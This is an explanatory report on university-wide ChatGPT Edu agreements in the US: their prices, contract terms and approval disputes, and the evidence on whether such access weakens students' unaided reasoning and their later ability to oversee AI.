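# Campus-wide AI agreements and students' ability to reason without AI

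## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A campus-wide AI agreement is a contract that gives all or most students and staff of a university or school system access to a vendor's AI system. The institution usually buys a general-purpose chatbot, much the same as the one people use at home, with added features for institutions. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began selling such a version to universities in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Edu* lists single sign-on, which lets people log in with their university account, controls for setting the permissions of user groups, and a promise not to train OpenAI's models on users' conversations. On ordinary accounts, including paid ones, OpenAI trains on conversations by default, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu and Public ChatGPT Feature Comparison*. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon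 to be available for eligible CU faculty* says that each campus manages its own closed environment. People enter it with a university email address after a short training and keep access while they study or work there.

California State University has also signed a systemwide agreement with OpenAI, and the University of California did so in November 2026. All three universities leave decisions about classroom use to faculty. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* describes AI use as voluntary, and the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports that University of California faculty decide whether their courses use AI. How the access is used therefore depends on students and their teachers. The question is how this access affects students' ability to reason without AI, and whether that matters for how well people can later oversee AI.

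### The worry as a chain of claims

Critics at California State University argue that students who have AI summarise their readings or complete their assignments miss the skills and knowledge that a degree should give them (Mills Rodrigo, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, 2026). A committee of faculty, students and staff at MIT (2026) wrote that the university's greatest concern should be that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn". GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) covers a study by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which describes a loop in which students hand over more and more of their thinking to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output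 without enough scrutiny.

These statements run several claims together. Pulled apart, they form a chain of four, each of which can be true or false:

1. The agreement changes how students use AI.
2. That use lowers what students can do unaided.
3. The loss lasts.
4. People with weaker unaided skill are worse at overseeing AI.

An agreement may not change student use at all, because students had free chatbots before any university signed one. University of California officials gave existing AI use as a reason to sign, arguing that the agreement puts that use under terms the university has negotiated. Having a seat, meaning one person's right to use the product, also does not mean a student will use it regularly. The kind of use matters as much as the amount. In tutoring use, a student asks the AI to explain something or to set practice questions. In delegating use, the student has it produce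 the work to be handed in. An agreement could increase one without changing the other. If it changes neither, students may still be losing skill to AI, but the agreement is not the cause and cancelling it would not help.

"Loss" here means the gap between what a student can do now and what she could have done had she used AI less, or differently. A student who delegates every assignment in a statistics course, for example, has usually failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it. The research is difficult mostly because nobody can directly observe what she could have done. The gap may close as soon as a later course requires the material, or it may widen because that course builds on what she lacks.

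A lasting gap would be a serious problem for a university even if it had no bearing on AI. The claim about oversight extends the problem to everyone who will depend on these graduates to check what AI systems produce. That claim could be false even if the other three are true, because people may be able to check AI outputs well enough with automated tests or a second AI system, and need little of the underlying skill themselves. The oversight worry depends on all four claims, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance.

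A separate claim concerns vendor lock-in, which occurs when switching costs (the money, time and work lost in changing vendors) keep a customer with a vendor it would otherwise leave. If lock-in is strong, a university that discovers harm in the third year may struggle to reverse the new habits and the loss that comes with them. A university has less reason to hesitate before signing if lock-in is weak, because a mistake is easier to correct.

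### Reasoning, oversight, AI literacy and grades

Independent reasoning is working out and judging an answer without AI help. A student who can produce a proof but cannot tell whether it is sound has only part of this ability. The ability also varies by subject. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report on a feature in the journal *Nature*, cites the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, who holds that critical thinking only makes sense within a particular discipline. A neurologist, for example, may be poor at judging a cardiology case. To judge an experiment, a scientist needs the relevant theory and methods and a sense of what evidence would count against the hypothesis. A university that wants to know whether its economics students still reason well therefore has to test them on economics.

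Oversight competence is the knowledge and skill a person needs to notice when an AI output is wrong and to correct or reject it. It is one ingredient of good oversight among several. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
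- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do
- self-control, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to do the job

Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet these conditions, not as a condition itself, though they add that someone without it is unlikely to be effective at all. In their example, a doctor with long experience of diagnosing a disease will be better at recognizing when a system has the diagnosis wrong. The same doctor would still fail if they had no authority to overrule the system, or only three seconds to do it.

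The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so current students will be among the people who carry them out.

People who see a system's output before they have thought about a case tend to let it influence their judgment. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to show overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds. This remedy assumes that overseers can reach a sound judgment unaided, so it makes oversight competence depend on independent reasoning.

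AI literacy differs from both. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for it in June 2026. The Commission's *Building AI literacy for the future* (2026) describes it as the knowledge and skills students need to use AI responsibly, safely and ethically. It overlaps with oversight competence. A recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists "an adequate level of AI literacy" as part of the competence that overseers need. But AI literacy alone is not enough for oversight, because a student may know that chatbots invent citations and make mistakes in algebra and still be unable to find an algebra mistake in a chatbot's answer.

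There is some evidence that familiarity with AI does little to protect students' independent reasoning. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Prior experience with generative AI did not protect them from disengaging from their coursework, and those with more confidence in their computer skills were more prone to it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of an AI literacy workshop, students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot during a science task nor how well they did on it. Training certificates are therefore poor evidence that a university's students can reason independently.

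Grades used to be a reasonable measure of independent reasoning but are now a bad one. The MIT committee found that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum. According to 孙's report, Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, let an AI agent take an online course, and it did all the assignments and joined the class discussions by itself. Coursework grades can therefore rise while students' reasoning gets worse.

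### Offloading, and why effort matters

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think*, which covers a research review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, calls offloading almost as old as the human brain and gives pen and paper, hand gestures and the internet as examples. Generative AI extends the range of tasks people can offload. Someone who uses a search engine still has to sift and compare pages, while a chatbot can do the sorting and summarising, and often the inference as well.

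This matters because learning depends largely on effort. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork distinguish storage strength, how firmly a memory is established, from retrieval strength, how easily it comes to mind at a given moment. Rereading a worked solution raises retrieval strength at once, so it feels like learning, but it adds little to storage strength. Recalling the method with difficulty a week later adds much more. Students tend to mistake retrieval strength for storage strength and choose comfortable methods that work badly. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this finding to AI tutors, arguing that the smooth conversation and instant answers students rate highly may remove the useful struggle. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo makes the same point in 孙's report. Testing oneself, summarising from memory and spacing out study feel slow, but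 they usually produce better memory and understanding than passive reading or asking an AI.

A student who reads a chatbot's correct solution and finds it obvious has not recalled anything from memory, and she may also misjudge what she knows. 孙 describes a 2021 study in which people who had searched with Google mistook the internet's knowledge for their own and overestimated how well they would answer questions without it.

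These objections don't apply to every use of AI. A chatbot that quizzes students and refuses to give the answer makes them work harder. But students may not want this. Some students in Yan's study avoided AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning, because this took longer, and preferred ChatGPT's direct answers.

The best argument for offloading is that it can free effort for harder work. In MIT's advanced software engineering class, projects used to be small and somewhat unrealistic because a term is short. With AI coding tools, students can now build software close to commercial quality in a single term, which leaves them time to study how well different designs work in realistic use. The committee wonders whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. If they don't, some decline in that skill is acceptable, much as most people no longer mind being slow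 at long division. But the committee also thinks, with architecture students in mind, that fundamentals matter more once AI widens what students can attempt. Deciding which skills students still need is a judgment about education that a university can't settle by experiment.

### How to read the evidence

In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and less critical thinking in their coursework. AI use may have caused this, but the result is equally consistent with students who never liked thinking hard about coursework being more likely to take up AI. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of causal paths that they assume in advance. With answers from a single survey, such a model cannot establish which way the causation runs.

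A randomised trial deals with this problem. Researchers randomly assign some students to work with AI and others to work without it. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in talent, diligence and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. The limits are mostly practical, since trials tend to be short and the researchers choose the tool and the task. Trials are good evidence on whether a certain kind of use lowers unaided skill, but much weaker evidence on whether a loss lasts for years or whether a contract changes what students do when they study on their own.

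An unaided assessment is a test or task done without access to AI, usually in person and supervised. If students can use a chatbot during the test, the score reflects what the student and the chatbot can do together. Asking students how much they learned is no substitute for testing them. In a study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people who scored in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Timed unaided exams leave little room for deliberation, so the MIT committee would prefer more oral exams and more in-class conversations about work done at home.

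Studies use different tests, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out a group's scores are, and the effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the SD. If an exam has an SD of 15 points and one group averages 3 points higher than the other, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, and a loss of 0.2 SD moves that student to about the 42nd. A gain of 0.5 SD moves the student to about the 69th. Because the effect depends on the spread of scores, the same 3 points would be 0.3 SD in a selective class with an SD of only 10 points.

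Universities do not sign contracts by lot, so studies of whole institutions need another method. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Take two invented universities that set the same supervised exam each year, one of which signs an agreement between the two sittings:

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
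| University with an agreement | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| University without one | 68 | 70 | +2 |

Scores fell by 1 point at the university that signed the agreement and rose by 2 at the other, perhaps because the second exam was easier. The estimated effect of the agreement is therefore −1 − 2 = −3 points, or −0.2 SD if the SD is again 15. Looking only at the university that signed would suggest an effect of just −1 point.

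The calculation assumes that without the agreement, scores at both universities would have changed by the same amount. This is plausible if several years of earlier scores show the two moving together, but not if the university that signed was already falling behind. Students at the second university also have chatbots, on free or personal accounts, so the comparison measures only what the agreement adds to the AI use that was happening anyway. AI could be lowering scores at both universities at the same rate, and the estimate would still be zero.

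## What campus-wide AI agreements cost and contain

At least four American public university systems have bought ChatGPT Edu for all their students and employees, at publicly known prices. California State University's agreement is OpenAI's largest with any higher education institution, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*. The first contract ran for 18 months from January 2025 and cost about $17 million. In May 2026 the university renewed it for three years at $13 million a year. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that the renewal raises the number of users from 500,000 to 675,000 and lets students keep their access for up to a year after they graduate.

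The University of Colorado signed a three-year ChatGPT agreement with OpenAI, renewable annually, at $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users. The university's central office pays for the first year. After that, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access*, each campus decides how many seats to fund, so coverage could shrink even if the agreement stays in place.

The University of Maine System has a two-year agreement that began on July 1, 2026 and costs $1.4 million in total. It is paying for the first year out of unbudgeted investment income. When it announced the deal, it had not decided how to fund the second year.

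The University of California's deal runs for one year from December 1, 2026 and costs $1.2 million. It builds on a three-year purchasing agreement with two optional extra years, described in University of California's *OpenAI* (2024), under which individual campuses bought seats with their own money. Under the new deal, the system pays for basic access for everyone. The system also has suppliers besides OpenAI, and UCLA had already given its students access to Google's Gemini chatbot.

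The last column of this table divides the yearly price by the number of people or seats:

| Agreement | Length | Price | People or seats | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California State, first contract | 18 months from January 2025 | $16.92 million in total | 533,000 students and staff | $21 |
| California State, renewal | 3 years from July 2026 | $13 million a year | 533,000 students and staff | $24 |
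| Colorado | 3 years, renewable annually | $2 million a year | up to 100,000 seats | $20 |
| Maine | 2 years from July 2026 | $1.4 million in total | student headcount not announced | unknown |
| University of California | 1 year from December 2026 | $1.2 million | 565,000 students and staff | $2 |

Maine's price per person is probably in the same range as Colorado's. At $20 a person, Maine's $700,000 a year would cover 35,000 people, including a little over 5,000 faculty and staff.

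A full year of systemwide access cost California State $28 per eligible person under its first contract and costs $24 under its second. The price per seat fell further, from $30 to about $19 a year. The $21 figure for the first contract is lower than $28 because it is an average over two very different periods. From January to June 2025, the university paid $1.92 million for 40,000 seats, or $8 per seat per month. For the next 12 months, it paid $15 million for 500,000 seats, or $2.50 per seat per month.

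California State University gives the new price as "$1.60 per user", without naming a period, and compares it with $8 per user per month from the closest rival. The $1.60 must also be monthly, because $13 million a year divided by 675,000 users and 12 months comes to $1.60. Those 675,000 seats are about 142,000 more than the university has students and staff. Some of the extra seats will go to recent graduates. Others may stay empty, since *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that only about 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts by September 2026. The renewal costs roughly $52 a year per activated account.

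The University of California figure is the least certain. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, but the 265,000 may include people who work at the university's hospitals and clinics, which the deal leaves out. This matters little for the comparison, because the deal would cost only $4 per student even if it covered no faculty or staff.

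### Why one seat costs $2 and another $144

UC Davis, one of the University of California's ten campuses, has bought ChatGPT Edu seats individually for its faculty and staff. Each seat used to cost $240 a year. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* puts the new price at $144, still nearly 70 times the systemwide deal's cost per person.

Part of the price gap comes from who holds the seats. At UC Davis, people have to request a seat and find a university account to charge it to, so those who get one probably use it a good deal. A systemwide contract also pays for people who never sign in, who cost the vendor almost nothing to serve. This can't explain the whole gap, because California State's $52 per activated account is still only about a third of the UC Davis price, though some of those accounts must belong to people who signed in once and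 never came back.

The products also differ. A UC Davis seat includes unlimited use of the basic models, three generated images and five "Deep Research" queries in any 24 hours, and 100 credits a week. People can spend the credits on advanced models, coding help, or more images and research queries. The University of California's $1.2 million covers only the basic models. The advanced models require paid credits, at a 20% discount, although OpenAI has waived the usual $10 monthly fee for Codex, its coding assistant. The $1.2 million is therefore a minimum, and the final bill depends on how many credits people buy.

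California State also seems to have bought a cheaper grade of seat. Its first contract lets it upgrade chosen users to the "standard ChatGPT Edu offering" for another $5.50 a month. With the $2.50 it was already paying, a standard seat would have cost $8 a month, the same price as each of the first 40,000 seats. That is $96 a year, much closer to what UC Davis pays.

These limits probably do little to keep students from delegating their work to AI. An unlimited basic model is usually enough to write an essay or solve a problem set, and the credits mostly limit long research reports, images and heavy coding. The cheapest agreement could therefore affect students' independent reasoning as much as the most expensive one.

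Some of the remaining gap may be a volume discount, or a low price that OpenAI accepts to win customers who will pay more later. None of these documents shows what a seat costs OpenAI to provide. In its contract with California State, OpenAI certifies that it does not sell any product in California as a "loss leader", roughly a product sold below cost to draw customers to other products. But this is one of many standard declarations in the contract, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI set this price.

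### What the first California State contract contains

CalMatters, a California news site, posted the full text of the *CSU OpenAI Services Agreement* in 2026. Both sides had signed it on January 17, 2025, and it covers the first 18 months. It is essentially OpenAI's standard agreement for large organisations with California's public procurement clauses added.

**Data.** The contract bars OpenAI from training models on users' conversations and, unless the university explicitly agrees, from using them to improve its services. The attached data processing addendum, which takes precedence where it conflicts with the main agreement, contains an exception. OpenAI may still use information derived from personal data "to improve OpenAI's systems and services" if it has removed or aggregated whatever identifies a person or the university. Neither document specifies whether this could include training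 a model. Individual users may also be able to share their data. When CalMatters tested the product, data sharing was off by default but users could switch it on, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, a reprint of the CalMatters story.

When the contract ends, OpenAI has 30 days to delete the content, and the university may export its data first. This export option helps the university more than it helps departing students. The University of Colorado, for example, tells users they cannot directly move their full chat history to a personal account, so they have to copy what they want to keep or ask the chatbot for a summary.

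**Termination.** The university had no general right to cancel early. It could leave if OpenAI broke the contract and failed to fix the breach within 30 days, or if OpenAI went out of business or became insolvent. It could also leave, with a partial refund, if an update made the service materially worse or if OpenAI weakened its security. Another clause released it from further payments if the state legislature did not provide the money for a later fiscal year. None of these clauses would have let the university leave because its students were learning less, so it would have had to wait for the contract to expire. Under the renewal, California State can cancel each year with advance notice.

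The contract did not renew automatically. If the university renewed and cut its seats by no more than half, OpenAI had to keep the price per seat the same. The university could therefore have kept 250,000 seats, about the number activated by September 2026, for $7.5 million a year. Instead, it chose to buy 675,000 seats for $13 million, which lowered the price per seat from $30 to about $19 but made the bill much larger. This makes sense if the university expects many more people to start using the product or thinks everyone should have the option.

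**Usage caps.** The contract bars the university from bypassing OpenAI's usage limits, but the order form sets no limit on messages. The order form refers to a list of features in an exhibit that is blank in the public copy, so it is unclear what the cheaper seats lacked.

Under the order form, the university received $3,000 a month in free credit for OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to build their own tools on the company's models. A campus would need the API to build, for example, a tutor that asks questions and withholds answers. Spread over 500,000 users, the credit comes to 0.6 cents per person per month. The university could buy more at OpenAI's list prices, but almost all of what it paid under the agreement was for the general-purpose chatbot.

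**Liability.** For most claims, neither side can owe the other more than the university paid in the previous 12 months, which under this contract was at most about $17 million. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breaches of confidentiality or each side's promises to cover certain third-party claims. OpenAI warrants that the service will work as its documentation describes, but not that its answers will be accurate. The university is solely responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output". In practice, whoever reads the answer has to do this, and that person is very often a student. The contract therefore depends on users being good at checking answers, but contains nothing to ensure that they are.

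The contract with OpenAI sets no measure of learning. It doesn't require the university or OpenAI to test students, to track how much they use the AI for tutoring and how much for delegating work, or to report the results. The closest provision lets the university export its data at any time, for the stated purpose of keeping records. The contract is very detailed on other matters, and requires OpenAI to encrypt data, carry automobile insurance of $1 million per accident, run background checks and report a data breach within 72 hours.

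California State says on a web page that it will measure AI's impact on learning outcomes as part of its wider AI strategy, but it can revise or drop that statement at any time. The Daily Bruin reports that the University of California deal includes one related commitment, which is that campuses will teach researchers how to check work produced by AI. The commitment does not mention undergraduates.

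### How the universities decided

*Big university system is embracing AI* (Gaines, 2026) reports that California State bought its first 18 months without inviting competing bids. Although Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, two San Francisco State University professors, followed AI in higher education closely, they first heard that the university had been negotiating with OpenAI when the deal was announced in February 2025. They describe their shock in Xpress Magazine's *A conversation with Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln*.

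Faculty opponents delivered a petition against renewal in January 2026, and by March more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed it, according to Mills Rodrigo. The petition, Action Network's *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, describes the product as a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed or trained for education, and claims that it matches the free version of ChatGPT in everything except privacy and security. Nik Janos and Zach Justus, two professors at California State's Chico campus, counter that without the agreement some students would be left with a more limited free version and everyone's data would be less secure. Because the exhibit is blank, it is hard to tell how much the features of the two versions differed.

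The critics also objected to the cost. The university system faces $144 million in budget cuts. In an article published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), critics complain that the administration on their own campus was proposing to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty while the system paid OpenAI almost $1 million a month. Cancelling the agreement would have saved $13 million a year, only about 9% of the cuts.

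The administration replied that it had consulted widely before renewing. Its Generative AI Advisory Committee and three subcommittees unanimously recommended renewal, and the administration says it has involved nearly 100,000 people in shaping its approach to AI. The unanimity is a little surprising, because majorities of both students and faculty said in a recent survey that they doubted the benefits of AI for education. The committees may not have represented wider opinion, though a person can doubt that AI improves education and still prefer a secure version to an insecure one.

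Maine did invite bids and received four that fully qualified. ChatGPT Edu scored higher than the alternatives based on Google's products. The complaint in Maine was about the working group that had recommended a systemwide tool. According to USM Free Press (2026), a student newspaper at the University of Southern Maine, the administration described the process as inclusive of students, but the group's report appears to list only one, who has since graduated. Ted Campbell, the student body president there, thought the report covered the downsides of AI too briefly.

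At Colorado, a working group of faculty and staff first decided to buy a commercial product, then wrote guiding principles and recommended OpenAI. The president and the campus chancellors approved the choice. The university lists ten members of the group, none of whom is a student.

All three systems have published the criteria or principles behind their choice, and none of these include evidence about learning. California State lists data privacy, continuity for existing users, price, room for more users and opportunities to explore AI. Maine scored functionality, data protection, total cost, fit with existing systems and "education features", which describes the product rather than its effect on students. One of Colorado's principles, that AI should support human judgment and not replace it, comes closest to a concern for independent reasoning, but it includes no way to check this. A buyer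 in early 2025 would have found little evidence on how any particular vendor's product affected learning. That is a reason to build some measurement into the contract, but the one contract whose text is public has none.

The dispute at the University of California was mainly about who should have had a say in the decision. The Academic Council, the executive body through which faculty help run the university, learned of the pending agreement on October 21, 2026. On October 30 it asked the university's president, James Milliken, to delay the purchase so that the administration could consult faculty properly. The council's chair, Susannah Scott, wrote that the council opposed neither AI in general nor giving researchers access to it. The university went ahead on November 19 and told the faculty senate of its final decision one hour before the public announcement. Scott wrote the next day that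 faculty disagreed about the merits of the deal but were united in their concern about how the administration had made the decision. *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (Melhado, 2026) reports that faculty leaders called the deal "unwise".

Milliken answered that buying access is different from setting academic policy, because the deal requires nobody to use the tools. That is true, but the university also defends the deal on grounds of equity, because some students can afford good AI tools and others cannot, and free access lets more of them use AI for their studies. Free access improves equity only if it changes what some students do, and if it does, it will affect teaching even though no academic rule has changed. If the agreement changes very little, the faculty have less to worry about, but it also does much less for equity than the university hoped.

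## How much an agreement changes student use of AI

A campus-wide agreement can help or harm students' independent reasoning only through the AI use that it adds or alters. For the average student, its effect is a sum over kinds of use:

*change in unaided skill = Σₖ (change in useₖ × effectₖ)*

The subscript k stands for a kind of use, such as tutoring or delegating. The change in useₖ is the share of all students who take up that kind of use because of the agreement, minus the share who give it up. The effectₖ is the resulting change in those students' unaided skill, in standard deviations (SD). These students may differ from the typical user. For example, a student who ignored chatbots until her university paid for one will probably use it more cautiously than a student who has had an account since 2022.

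If 95% of students already use AI, the agreement leads the remaining 5% to start, and each new user loses 0.2 SD, then the average falls by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 SD. On an exam with an SD of 15 points, the average drops by 0.15 points and each new user loses 3. No university would notice the drop in the average, even though one student in twenty is a new user.

The result changes if existing users change their habits. Some may delegate more because a paid account lifts the limits of the free one, or because they assume that the university approves of a tool it hands out. Others may move from delegating to tutoring use, perhaps because the university teaches them how. This table adds both possibilities, again with invented numbers:

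| Assumed change | Share of all students | Effect on each | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users start using AI | 5% | −0.2 SD | −0.010 SD |
| 30% of existing users delegate more | 28.5% | −0.1 SD | −0.029 SD |
| 20% of existing users switch to tutoring use | 19% | +0.1 SD | +0.019 SD |
| Total | | | −0.020 SD |

In this example, increased delegation by existing users lowers the average almost three times as much as new users do. A university that only counts how many students use AI would miss that increase.

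### Accounts, training and the survey at California State

By September 2025, students and employees of California State had activated more than 140,000 accounts, according to The Orion, the student newspaper at the Chico campus. That was about 27% of those eligible. A year later the share was about 47%, so more than half had never signed in. Even an activated account may get little use. The Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026) quotes Landon Block, a political science student at San Luis Obispo, who had used his account only once.

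Researchers at San Diego State University, a California State University (CSU) campus, surveyed the whole CSU system in fall 2025. They invited more than 470,000 students and 61,000 employees (Price, 2026, *New Report From California State University (CSU)*). They received 94,060 responses, a response rate of about 18% (17% for students and 22% for employees) (California State University, 2026, *Ahead of the Curve*). Participation was voluntary, and students with no interest in AI may have ignored the survey. The university warns that the results may not represent everyone.

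| | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80,626 | 6,085 | 7,349 |
| Regularly use AI | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Get AI tools through the institution | about 25% | more than 50% | 68% |
| Report a positive effect | 64%, on their learning | 56%, on teaching and research | 72%, on their work |

About 35% of students also said AI had negatively affected their learning, and 52% of faculty reported a negative effect on their teaching and research. These are opinions, so they don't establish whether AI made anyone better or worse at reasoning.

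The survey is more useful on which tools people use. It found that 84% of student respondents used ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI*, about a quarter of those students used the university's version, while most used the free one. So roughly 21% of student respondents were using ChatGPT Edu, months after the university had bought enough seats for nearly everyone. Even if all of these ChatGPT Edu users had just started delegating to AI and lost 0.2 SD each, the average student would have lost only 0.04 SD, and most of these users had surely used a chatbot before. This calculation leaves out anyone who stayed on the free version but delegated more because the university seemed to approve.

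Students at California State also don't seem to use AI much more than students elsewhere. eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'* covers a survey in which 86% of students at four-year colleges had used AI for academic work in the past year. The survey questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

The agreement lifted fewer limits than its critics and supporters tend to assume. Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* lists two models. It caps the better one, GPT-4o, at 10 messages every five hours and allows unlimited use only of the smaller GPT-4o mini, although Piedmont Exedra describes access under the first contract as unlimited. A student working through a long problem set could hit the GPT-4o cap in one sitting. She could continue with the smaller model, but she could have delegated much of the same work with a free account.

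The university's voluntary AI training might have moved students towards tutoring use, but only 0.7% of them (about 3,300) had completed it by April 2026, compared with 16% of faculty. Students didn't get much instruction in class either. In the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 66.8% of students disagreed that their professors teach them to use AI effectively.

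### Has anyone isolated the effect of an agreement?

Nobody seems to have measured how much an agreement changes student use of AI. San Diego State University comes closest, having surveyed its students in 2023 and 2024, before the agreement, and again in 2025. In results it presented in October 2024, 56% of students said AI helped their learning and 24% felt that their professors encouraged its use. In the systemwide survey a year later, the figures were 64% and 39%. The agreement may have contributed, but AI models improved a good deal over the same period, and the later figures cover 22 campuses. The respondents also changed. San Diego State's *AI Survey* reports a response rate of 21% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. Separating these causes would require a comparison with a similar university that had no agreement.

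The usage logs that universities normally look at don't show whether students are using AI as a tutor or delegating their work to it. According to Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*, administrators see daily active users and the number of messages sent to each model, among other data, but do not routinely read the conversations. The logs also miss whatever students do elsewhere. Watkins, in *OpenAI's Education Pitch Has a Free Version Problem*, points out that nobody can stop an 18-year-old from switching to another AI tool halfway through an assignment. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) uses logs from an AI tutor that came with a learning platform, covering more than 10,000 classes at 573 institutions, but it has no official course grades to compare with them, so even this large dataset cannot connect use to learning.

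Researchers can classify conversations by purpose if they have access to them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), they randomly assigned some students to a group with ChatGPT accounts and permission to use AI. This raised AI use by 66 percentage points. An AI model then sorted the conversations:

- 56% of these students asked for explanations of concepts.
- 29% had ChatGPT draft responses.
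- 23% had it edit responses.
- 16% had it summarise readings.

So students used the same account both for tutoring and for delegating work. But a campus-wide agreement would probably add far less than the 66 points, because this experiment changed permission as well as access. At most universities, students without a seat can already use a free chatbot, and many of their teachers allow it.

The University of Maryland came closer to testing institutional access. It built a study assistant on OpenAI's technology that answers questions from each course's materials, and ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025 before deciding whether to offer it to everyone. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access used it. Access slightly lowered final grades. If only students who used the assistant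 were affected, their average loss must have been much larger than the average across everyone with access. For example, a fall of 0.03 SD across everyone with access would mean an average fall of 0.2 SD among users. Final grades don't specifically measure what students can do without AI, and the provost said the study produced no clear findings. The university is still holding back the wider release, which seems sensible.

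Low take-up may partly reflect a lack of promotion. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos tested an AI assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university. Encouraging a random group of students to try it before the midterm raised awareness and reported use. The Cal State Student Association says that many students don't know ChatGPT Edu is available to them. The agreement could therefore increase student use more if the university promoted it more, even with no change to the contract.

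Many chatbots also have a study mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. No university with a campus-wide agreement appears to have published how many students use it or how it affects them. The nearest evidence comes from other tools. *One Click Away* reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where the AI tutor Khanmigo was set to coach pupils and withhold answers. Maths achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. But the pupils used Khanmigo in scheduled remedial sessions, whereas university students choose their own tools, even when a deadline is close.

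Restrictions can also backfire. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam. Those who had to read by themselves before they could use an AI tutor scored 0.21 SD lower than those who could use it throughout. Students who find a study mode annoying may also go back to the ordinary chatbot, which the students in Yan's study preferred.

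### The case for signing

Supporters' main argument for the California State agreement is equity. Before it, some students paid for AI subscriptions and others used free versions. James Frazee, San Diego State's head of information technology, could see this in the university's data because many people had signed up for ChatGPT with their university email addresses. The survey found little difference between groups in how many students use AI at all, so the gap is in which version they can afford. The shares of regular users in different racial and ethnic groups are within five percentage points of each other, and first-generation students (the first in their family to attend college) use AI about as much as others.

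A subscription provided under a campus agreement can close that gap for students who want one. Sejal Daterao, a master's student at Long Beach, told NPR that she would struggle to pay for one herself. But equal access is valuable only if the tool helps students. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the estimated drops in grades and course-site participation were larger for first-generation students. This was a single trial of a different tool, but the results should worry anyone who defends an agreement mainly as a way to help first-generation students.

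The data-protection argument is sound but limited, because most students at California State were still using free accounts, which the contract does not protect. The student association says some preferred free accounts because they feared the university would monitor ChatGPT Edu. The Orion quotes a Chico State official who says that nobody actively monitors conversations, although the university can access detailed data in certain cases, such as an investigation of a policy violation. Students therefore have some reason to worry. The data-protection argument is stronger for staff, who handle other people's records and mostly use AI through the institution already.

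Shared guidance would be a strong reason to sign if agreements reliably produced it. McQuiston (2025) covers research at the University of Southern California which found that most students use AI for quick answers unless their professors direct them towards deeper use. This suggests that teaching affects how students use AI more than access does. But California State promised clear and consistent guidance only when it renewed its agreement, more than a year after signing, and Local News Matters reports that it had no details to give then. A university can also provide guidance and training without buying a chatbot. San Diego State wrote guidelines in response to its own 2023 survey, before there was any agreement, and now requires first-year students to earn a small credential in AI use.

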